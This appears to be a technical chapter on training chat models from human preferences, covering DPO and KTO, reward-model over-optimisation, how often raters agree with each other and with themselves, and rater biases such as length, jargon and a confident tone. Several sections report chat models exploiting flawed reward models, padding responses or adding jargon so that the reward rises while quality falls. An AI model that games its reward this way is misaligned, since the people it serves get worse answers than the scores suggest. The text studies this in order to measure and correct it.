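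In the comparison between A and B, suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model gives A a log-probability of −40 and B one of −38. These values are low because any particular long response has a tiny probability. Before training, the chat model is identical to the starting model, so both implied rewards are 0 and the loss is 0.693. Training raises A's log-probability and lowers B's to reduce the loss. If one update changes them to −38 and −41, the implied rewards become 0.2 and −0.3. The difference of 0.5 gives A a 0.622 probability of being preferred to B and lowers the loss to 0.474.

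The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it can fall even if the chat model becomes less likely to write the better response. If an update took A to −42 and B to −47, the loss would be even lower, at 0.403, but the model would write both responses less often than before. The lost probability would go to other responses, which the reviewer may never have seen.

Wang and colleagues compared DPO with reinforcement learning, starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the starting model scored 55.7, the best DPO version 52.9, and PPO 58.6. REINFORCE, a simpler form of reinforcement learning that compares each response with three others to the same prompt, scored 85.0. DPO improved on the starting model in two other tests, but it never beat either form of reinforcement learning.

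This fits the pattern that Swamy and colleagues set out to explain, but the methods weren't tested on entirely equal terms. The reward model used for PPO and REINFORCE was trained on reviewers' scores as well as their comparisons, whereas DPO used only the comparisons. An AI model judged all three tests, so they don't show how much people would notice the difference.

### KTO, for a single thumbs up or down

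DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but a user who clicks a thumbs-up button has usually seen only one. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) can learn from such ratings. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

KTO uses the same implied reward as DPO, without the part containing Z. I will call this h in the formulas below.

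For a thumbs up: loss = 1 − σ(h − z)

For a thumbs down: loss = 1 − σ(z − h)

The reference point, z, is β times an estimate of how far the chat model has drifted overall. A thumbs up therefore trains the model to make the response more probable relative to that drift, so a general increase is not enough. Developers can also weight thumbs up and thumbs down differently, for example if users click one much more often than the other.

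In the worked example, a user might give A, B and C a thumbs up and D a thumbs down. If A's implied reward is 0.2 and z is 0.05, A's loss is 0.463. If D's implied reward is −0.3, its loss is 0.413. The ratings no longer record that the reviewer preferred A to B, but the program can use each one without a second response for comparison.

KTO also treats surprising judgements differently from DPO. DPO updates the model most strongly when the model ranks a pair badly wrong. KTO's update is strongest when h is close to z, and weakens as h moves away from z in either direction. If a user approves of a response with an implied reward of −5, the update is only about a fortieth of its maximum strength. This limits the damage from an accidental click, but the model also learns little from a correct judgement that contradicts what it has learned so far.

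### When a higher reward makes responses worse

All of these methods push the chat model towards responses that look good according to a limited set of judgements. As the push gets stronger, the reward can keep rising while people start to find the responses worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation models against an early version of their reward model, each with a weaker drift penalty than the last, and asked human reviewers to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, reviewers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher grades to summaries the reviewers liked less.

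Measuring this curve precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the reviewers with a model. They treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true ones, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They could then optimise against a small reward model and check the results with the large one as often as they liked.

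With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed these formulas:

best of n: gain = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the reward model, and b describes how quickly the benefit wears off. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gain from picking the best of n peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to about 150 responses. With about 22,000 responses, the gain falls to 0.75. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

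Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The drift penalty limited how far the chat model drifted, but at any given amount of drift the true reward was no higher than without the penalty. Stopping the training early would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

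Random errors in the reward model can't alone explain the decline. If the errors are independent of quality and vary as much as quality does, then under simple assumptions a response with a reward 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average, which is still an improvement. For quality to fall, the reward model must favour a feature that is more common in good responses in its training data but makes responses worse when the chat model takes it further, as can happen with length.

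Optimizing against an imperfect reward model doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its grades are all wrong, but it ranks responses perfectly, so picking the best of n can't lower quality. Other kinds of error can make quality fall from the start, or fall first and then recover.

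Overoptimization also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it followed the same formula in DPO and similar methods as in reinforcement learning, though the study used GPT-4's preferences in place of human ones.

More recently, Aouad and colleagues measured how much a reward model benefits from additional training data. They treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest true reward reached before over-optimisation set in. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise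 the peak by only about 40%.

The same pattern held when the researchers added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels. But besides making random mistakes, real reviewers can share a preference for the wrong thing, and more comparisons from the same people would then teach the reward model that preference more precisely. Aouad and colleagues also found each peak by consulting the true judge, which a company can do only by asking people. The researchers list tests with human preferences as future work.

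In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) use items that several people have rated to predict, before any training, how much people will benefit from optimising a particular reward. The prediction depends on how closely the reward follows the ratings and on whether items with unusually high rewards are as good as that relationship suggests. Two reward models that agree with people equally often can therefore lead to different results.

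Their predictions beat simpler ones on ratings of summaries, translations and stories, but they checked only very gentle optimisation, up to a KL divergence of 0.1. Even picking the better of two responses gives 0.19. In a small experiment with DPO, the gain, measured by a reward model rather than people, was about half of what the idealised calculation gave for the same drift.

Companies can also collect new judgements as the chat model changes. Meta did this for Llama 2, asking reviewers to compare responses from the latest version so that the reward model would stay accurate on the text it was grading. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

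## How often reviewers agree with each other and with themselves

Reward model training uses each judgement as evidence of which response is better. That evidence is more reliable if another reviewer would have made the same choice and if the same reviewer would make it again.

### Two ways to measure agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two reviewers who chose the better response in each pair by tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time.

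Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each kept the same mix of answers but assigned them at random. When two responses appear in random order, a reviewer should choose the left-hand one about half the time, so chance agreement is 50%. InstructGPT's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time. With chance agreement at 50%, that gives a kappa of (0.726 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.45, which is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

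Kappa can wrongly suggest that annotators are guessing when nearly every item gets the same answer. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a chat model should use what it remembers about a user. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but their kappa was 0 because, with so few rejections, the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%.

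When reviewers grade on a scale, researchers often measure agreement with weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two grades are. In the version that squares the distance, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5.

### Published figures

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who produced none of the data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, even though they had not taken the screening test. The second group may have judged easier pairs, so their higher agreement doesn't show that the test was useless.

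Agreement can depend a lot on how difficult the comparison is. For summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement ranged from about 65% for the least skilled contractors on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same reinforcement-learning model. On one set of comparisons, contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the contractors didn't necessarily predict the researchers' choices better than other researchers did.

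More recent datasets measure agreement in different ways. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculated weighted kappa for two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 model responses. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared ways of placing adverts in responses, and the researchers checked whether two random halves of the data gave the same overall result.

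| What people judged | Who judged it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to customers' prompts (InstructGPT, 2022) | Contractors who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| Responses to customers' prompts (InstructGPT, 2022) | Contractors who supplied none | 77.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (2020) | OpenAI researchers, with each other | 73% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (2020) | Contractors, with researchers | 77% |
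| Summaries of Reddit posts (2020) | Contractors, with each other | 72% |
| Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data | Two graduate students per pair (2025) | 59%; weighted kappa 0.43 |
| Chat responses in MultiPref (2024) | Four people per pair | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Chat responses in HelpSteer2 (2024), before filtering | Three to five people per pair | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Similarity of two responses (2026) | Annotators who shared items | Rank correlation 0.467 |
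| 300 model responses (2026) | Nine people | Mean correlation 0.967 |
| Adverts in responses (2026) | Two random halves of the data | Reliability 0.975 with adverts labelled, 0.966 without |

The rows count agreement differently, so their percentages can't be compared directly. The 59% for Anthropic's data comes from Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, who were allowed to choose neither response. If one student chose neither and the other picked a winner, that counted as disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues left out any comparison where either person was indifferent. Under that rule, the students' agreement could be as high as 76%.

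Filtering out annotations also changes the measured agreement. After filtering, NVIDIA's weighted kappa for helpfulness in HelpSteer2 was 0.791. Zhang and colleagues included the annotations that NVIDIA had removed and got 0.389 for preferences between the two responses.

The high reliability for adverts applies to average ratings. If any two people's ratings had a correlation of only 0.3, the average ratings of two groups of 80 such people would still have a correlation of about 0.97, because individual differences mostly cancel out. A company can therefore measure the average preference very precisely even if individual reviewers often disagree. The nine people's correlation of 0.967, however, compares individuals. It may be so high because the responses varied widely in quality, and people easily agree that gibberish is worse than a good answer.

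### If every disagreement were a mistake

A simple model shows what 72.6% agreement could mean. Suppose one response in every pair really is better, each reviewer picks it with the same probability, q, and their mistakes are independent. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

For 72.6% agreement, q is 0.836, so each reviewer is right about 84% of the time. (The equation's other solution, 0.164, would mean reviewers usually pick the worse response.) Reviewers are right more often than they agree because a mistake by either one usually causes a disagreement.

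If three reviewers vote, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.928

The majority of three is therefore right about 93% of the time, and the majority of five about 97%.

| Two reviewers agree | Each is right | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 77% | 87% |
| 72.6% | 84% | 93% |
| 77.3% | 87% | 95% |
| 85% | 92% | 98% |

We can check this model against data from Stiennon and colleagues. Their contractors agreed with each other 72% of the time. On the comparisons that enough contractors had judged, a single contractor also agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. Under the model, the majority of three contractors should agree with the researchers 78% of the time, and the actual figure was 77%.

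Reviewers' errors also lower a reward model's measured accuracy at predicting their choices. If each choice is right only 84% of the time, even a perfect reward model will score 84%. One that is right 90% of the time will score about 77%, and one that scores 72.6% is as good as a single reviewer. If the developer replaces the single choices in the test set with the majority of three, the same perfect model will score 93%. Accuracy figures are therefore comparable only when reviewers labelled the test sets in similar ways.

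But reviewers' mistakes are often not independent. If no reviewer looks up the invented grant in the earlier career example, they may all prefer the response that recommends it. Their agreement will then be 100%, and the formula will put their accuracy at 100% too. The researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but we can't use this number in the formula either, because one person may have persuaded the others of the wrong answer.

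### When the disagreement is about taste

The same numbers could arise even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose that on every pair, about 84% of people sincerely prefer one response and about 16% prefer the other. Two randomly chosen reviewers would still agree 72.6% of the time, and the majority of three would still pick the more popular response 93% of the time. But the minority's choices would not be errors, and a majority vote would only make their opinion less likely to appear in the results.

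Zhang and colleagues argue that most disagreement is of this second kind. They looked for pairs where reviewers preferred different responses and at least one reviewer felt strongly. This was true of 39% of the about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs to work out why reviewers had disagreed. The table gives the main causes, and one pair could have several.

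| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| An ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| How much knowledge the response assumes | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

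One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response covers the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. A HelpSteer2 prompt tells the model to pretend to be a database server. In one response, the model describes itself as a server, and in the other, it agrees to pretend and then shows a command prompt. In both cases, a sensible person might choose either response.

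This is good evidence that reasonable disagreement is common, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement is reasonable. The researchers inferred the causes from the text afterwards. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so if a tired reviewer clicked at random, someone reading the pair later could easily attribute the disagreement to length. The category closest to reviewer mistakes is errors in the response, which combines reviewers who missed the error with reviewers who noticed it but didn't mind. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

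If a pair divides reviewers evenly, the reward model should at least give the two responses similar rewards, but Zhang and colleagues found that it often doesn't. They trained reward models on each dataset and tested whether a small difference in reward identified the pairs that strongly divided reviewers. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, the Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Training on every reviewer's choice instead of the majority's didn't help.

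The researchers then trained a reward model to predict two numbers for each response, its average reward and how much that reward varies between people. During training, a difference of less than 0.5 between two rewards counted as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. This let them train the model to match the share of reviewers who gave each answer. The model predicted individual preferences as well as the Bradley–Terry model did. At finding the pairs that divided reviewers, it scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, so it can flag some of those pairs for special treatment but will miss many.

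### Asking the same person again

Showing reviewers the same pair twice is a better way to distinguish mistakes from taste. If all disagreement came from random mistakes, a reviewer would make new mistakes the second time and agree with themselves no more often than with anyone else. If it all came from settled tastes, they would agree with themselves every time.

Few studies of preferences have reviewers repeat their comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people did so after three days and chose the same response in only 68.0% of 75 pairs, and in 17 of the 29 pairs where they had first called one response slightly better. They changed their minds this often even though the prompts were their own and one response in each pair used personal information about them, so they were as well placed as anyone to judge what they had wanted.

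With so few repeats, the true rate could be anywhere from 57% to 78% overall, and from 41% to 74% for the slight preferences. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because each person contributed several pairs. The participants could also answer "about the same", so some of them may have become indifferent instead of reversing their preference. Everyone judged responses to their own prompts, so the study can't show whether people agreed with themselves more than with each other.

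The study's reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences, and participants repeated 73.9% of theirs. Under the simple model of mistakes, people who repeat themselves that often are right about 85% of the time, so a perfect reward model would predict about 85% of their preferences, and the study's model has room to improve. The repeat rate is lower than 85% because participants can make a mistake in either of two judgements, while the model's prediction is compared with only one.

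*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* found much steadier judgements, but its annotators rated how alike two responses were, which people may judge more consistently than which one is better. When annotators saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one on a five-point scale. Two random ratings would be that close about half the time, so the result is impressive only if there were many repeats. The correlation between different annotators' ratings of overall similarity was only 0.467. Their disagreement looks more like stable differences between people than random error.

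A group's standards can also change over time, even if its members are consistent from one day to the next. To check for this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one fixed model in most batches of work. The share of contractors who preferred the human-written summaries stayed roughly constant.

### Judgements without a settled preference

People may also give an answer without having any preference, often to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such answers are common enough to undermine how companies interpret reviewers' judgements. They draw on survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question again months later.

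Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of judgement. A reviewer may have no opinion at all, form one on the spot from whatever stands out, misread the task, or have a real preference. They propose checking for these by asking the same thing in different ways:

| What stays the same | What changes | What an inconsistent answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The item | The day | No real opinion |
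| The meaning | The wording | An opinion formed on the spot |
| The two responses | Their order | Careless reading or a shortcut |
| The value at stake | The item | No coherent position |

None of these checks can detect a reviewer who consistently interprets the question in an unusual way. If one reviewer thinks "helpful" means informative and another thinks it means comforting, both may pass every check and still disagree.

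The researchers first examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chat models' responses on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases where someone had scored the same response by the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave 89 and 15 to a correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases showed no real opinion, 14 showed an opinion formed on the spot, and only one reflected a real preference that the person hadn't fully settled.

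We can't tell from these examples how common the problem is. The researchers studied only the inconsistent cases, so 25 of 44 is not the share of all judgements that lack a real opinion. They also classified the cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk ended up in the no-opinion group.

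By their broader count for PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%) had scores at least 15 points apart. But only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, the responses differed, so the person may have had good reason to score them differently. In a robustness check in the appendix, the rate was 54.9% across a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, so the estimate depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count.

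The second dataset was PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues selected seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that, in three pairs, the two prompts asked for the same thing in different words. On these three pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The figure was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. This is better evidence that wording affects judgements, although a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

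They report a higher rate of inconsistency, 35.7%, across all seven pairs. However, in the other four pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a careful reviewer should rate the two differently. By the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies were differences of more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected.

### Noise or a different opinion?

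If some people's judgements are mostly noise, a company could improve its data by removing them. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the people with the most inconsistent ratings from PluriHarms, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The people who remained gave ratings 13 points higher on average than those removed.

Whether this removed noise depends on how the researchers measured inconsistency. They had three AI models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random groups of the same person's ratings. A low ratio means that the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly. The researchers didn't use repeated ratings of the same prompt.

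Suppose two people rate five prompts about privacy. The first is wary of the subject and gives them 80, 85, 90, 80 and 85. The second thinks only two of them ask for anything private and gives them 10, 20, 90, 30 and 80. The variance is 14 for the first person and 1,064 for the second. If random groups of either person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, dividing by that gives a ratio of about 0.01 for the first person and 1.06 for the second. By this measure the second person seems to be rating at random, though they may just have read each prompt more carefully.

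The filter also removed permissive reviewers more than strict ones, because people with higher ratios tended to give lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. But the same correlation would also appear if permissive people judged each request on its details while strict people reacted to the subject. In that case, removing the permissive people would make the dataset stricter by excluding their opinion.

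Noise could produce the same pattern, because someone who answers at random on a 100-point scale will average about 50 and so look permissive if most of the prompts are quite harmful. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations. In simulations with panels of five people, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. Removing a random half of the people would show how many verdicts change just because the panel is different.

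A more direct test would have people rate the same prompts again a week later. If the people with high ratios answered randomly the second time, the filter removed noise. If they gave the same lenient ratings again, it removed a minority view, or even half the range of opinion. The researchers also found that age, politics and other personal traits hardly predicted the ratio. This rules out a simple demographic explanation, but people with high ratios may still hold different opinions from the rest. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering by this measure improves a reward model.

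Earlier attempts give some reason to doubt that filtering judgements helps. Stiennon and colleagues found that the reward model did worse when they left out judgements that contractors had made with low confidence. Leaving out contractors who often disagreed with the others didn't help either.

Repeating a few items would be a cheaper first step than removing people. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each reviewer's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to spot someone answering at random. But if a reviewer gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, their true rate of agreement with themselves could be nearly 18 points above or below 80%. A company that also gives several reviewers the same items can compare how often they agree with themselves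 and with each other. Reviewers who agree with themselves much more than with each other probably have different standards or tastes.

### More judgements per pair, or more pairs?

A company with money for 30,000 judgements could have one reviewer judge each of 30,000 pairs, or three reviewers judge each of 10,000. Under the simple model of mistakes, the first option gives 30,000 labels, 84% of them right, and the second gives 10,000 labels, 93% of them right.

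As a rough rule, a label that is right with probability q is worth (2q − 1)² of a perfect label. This rule works best when the company wants to detect a weak pattern in many pairs. By this rule, the single judgements are worth about 13,600 perfect labels and the majority votes about 7,300. So if new pairs are easy to produce, it is usually better to collect one judgement on each of many pairs than several on each of fewer pairs. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI knew that combining several judgements would make each label more reliable, but they usually collected only one per comparison of summaries so that they could cover more comparisons. About 10–20% of each contractor's questions came from a shared pool, which was enough to monitor agreement.

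There is little direct evidence from chat models about whether it is better to collect several judgements of each pair or to collect more pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the same pairs in two ways, using either the majority's choice or every reviewer's choice as a separate example. The models trained on majority choices predicted individual reviewers' choices with 66.3% accuracy for MultiPref and 68.3% for HelpSteer2, compared with 64.8% and 67.8% for the models trained on every choice. Combining the judgements into a majority made little difference, but the experiment didn't test whether the money would have been better spent on more pairs.

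Other studies suggest that the choice of judgements a company collects matters more than the number. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a reward model with 8 billion parameters that beat the previous best openly available one, which had 70 billion. It was trained on 290,000 carefully selected pairs, only 1.8% of the full collection. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human part of the work, spending between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, and software selected most of the rest. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human preference datasets at equal cost and found that one widely used source gave substantially worse results than another. The gap remained after they removed duplicates and restricted the data to the same subject area. Collecting more of the weaker data might not close it.

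Repeated judgements are more valuable in a test set, where a developer may have to choose between models that differ by only a point or two. They also make sense when suitable prompts are scarce, such as questions about Romanian tax law. Only repeated judgements can show that reviewers disagree about a pair of responses, so a company that wants to treat such pairs differently has to pay for repeated judgements on at least part of its data.

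## What reviewers reward by mistake

Reviewers who agree with each other, and with their own earlier judgements, can all be wrong in the same way. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons, but a shared preference for, say, long responses does not.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use some simple formulas to follow a shared bias through training. Let p be the probability that an unbiased reviewer prefers the first of two responses. If a bias affects a fraction f of the judgements and raises that probability by δ, the reward model learns from an overall preference of:

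p + fδ

In one of their illustrations, f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15. If the two responses are equally good, the favoured one wins 53% of the time instead of 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gives it a reward advantage of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. If the starting model wrote both responses equally often, the ideal chat model under the drift penalty writes the favoured one e^(0.12/β) times as often as the other. This ratio is 1.27 when β is 0.5, 3.3 when β is 0.1, and about 400 when β is 0.02, the value used for InstructGPT. Real training only approximates this solution, but it moves in the same direction, so a bias of 3 percentage points among reviewers can become a strong habit in the chat model.

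Reviewers show a bias, the reward model learns it, and the chat model exploits it. Most studies measure only one or two of these three stages, and the results can differ between stages.

### Length

People tend to like longer responses. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowd workers gave longer responses higher scores, up to the point where the responses became repetitive. A longer response may deserve a higher score if it contains more useful information, but reviewers make a mistake when they give credit for words that add nothing.

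In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured the effect of length at all three stages. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three public datasets. Paid reviewers made the comparisons in the WebGPT data, and visitors' votes decided the better answer in the Stack Exchange data. For the third dataset, RLCD, a language model followed instructions to write a good and a bad response to each prompt, so no person chose between them.

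| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before reinforcement learning | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average length afterwards | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of the reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

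WebGPT's reviewers chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward model's grades correlated closely with length, and reinforcement learning more than doubled the average length. For the last row, Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length from before and after reinforcement learning. In the WebGPT experiment, only 2% of the reward gain remained, so nearly all of it came from longer responses. That figure is uncertain because few responses had similar lengths. With a stronger drift penalty, which kept responses shorter, 15% of a much smaller gain remained.

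The reward models seem to have exaggerated the bias because length is easy to learn. Even after several passes through the data, they gave most pairs of responses nearly equal rewards. When they gave one response a much higher reward, it was usually the longer one, including in many pairs where the shorter one had won.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to responses of a chosen length, somewhat longer than the starting model's average. In the WebGPT experiment, AI judges preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with a real reward model. The judges may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the result. When the researchers picked the longest of eight responses from the SFT model, these were longer than the length-trained model's responses but won only 48%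 of the time. So training for length had also changed something else about the responses. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model reached the target length by writing more descriptively.

They also tested several corrections, with mixed results:

- **Balancing the data.** They removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. With the Stack Exchange data, the average length after reinforcement learning fell to 148 tokens, and AI judges preferred these responses to the uncorrected model's 57% of the time. With the WebGPT data, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance.
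- **Adding mismatched pairs.** They added pairs in which a losing response to the right prompt beat a winning response to a different prompt. For WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to 0.35, and the reward model became slightly more accurate. The trained chat model's responses averaged 139 tokens instead of 230, and the judges liked them about as much.
- **Subtracting a penalty for length.** Reinforcement learning failed to raise the reward on two of the three datasets.

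A length correction therefore needs testing on each dataset. The use of AI judges is also a weakness of these tests, since people might have valued the shorter responses differently.

### Lists, jargon and vague claims

Formatting is harder to separate from quality than length is, because a well-organised response often has more useful content too. In 2024, the operators of the comparison site Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, published an analysis that tried to separate style from substance in visitors' votes. A more direct method is to change only one feature of a response.

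In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy affect which responses people and reward models prefer. GPT-4o rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote them again without it, so both versions in each pair were rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models.

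Reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people liked the lists about as much. The models had learned a preference that people share, so this is a mistake only if lists make a response less useful. But for jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

On average across the five features, people slightly preferred responses with less of a feature (correlation −0.12), while a reward model tended to choose responses with more of it (+0.36).

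The reward models' training data may partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 response pairs, when only one response contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. In ordinary responses, technical terms often come with expert knowledge, and a reviewer may choose such a response for the knowledge. A reward model trained on these choices can learn to reward the terms themselves. However, the training data came from several collections, and people may not have made all of the choices.

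Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs. They took pairs in which neither response had a particular fault, used GPT-4o to add the fault to the losing response, and trained the reward model to keep ranking that response lower. The table shows the change in how often the reward models disagreed with people.

| Feature | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|
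| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Lists | +4.7 points |

The correction worked best where the reward models had differed most from people's preferences. It did some harm for lists, because people like lists and the extra pairs trained the reward models to score them lower. The reward models' average score on RewardBench hardly changed, so they did not get worse at ordinary comparisons. The researchers didn't train a chat model with the corrected reward models, so it is unclear how much less jargon users would see.

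### A confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone makes reviewers miss factual errors. They instructed chat models to write authoritatively, as though they knew the subject well, or cautiously, as though they didn't. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked the errors in each response without seeing the instructions, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

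| Instruction to the model | Factual errors found by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd workers marked errors most often in the cautious responses, where the researchers found the fewest. They marked errors least often in the authoritative responses, at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

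The researchers checked only about 60 responses for each instruction, so each percentage represents roughly 6 to 15 responses with errors. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be due to chance. The evidence that crowd workers missed most errors is much stronger, although the researchers knew what they were testing and may have looked harder for errors in some responses than in others.

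The instructions already told the crowd workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so asking reviewers to check facts may not be enough. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour. At that rate, they typically spent less than three minutes reading a prompt and two responses and checking both responses for seven kinds of error. A company that wants reviewers to check facts probably has to pay for more time.

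A separate group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5. These scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the responses sounded to a third group. Better responses may sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that the tone raised the scores. But in an earlier experiment with the same design, a factual error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did.

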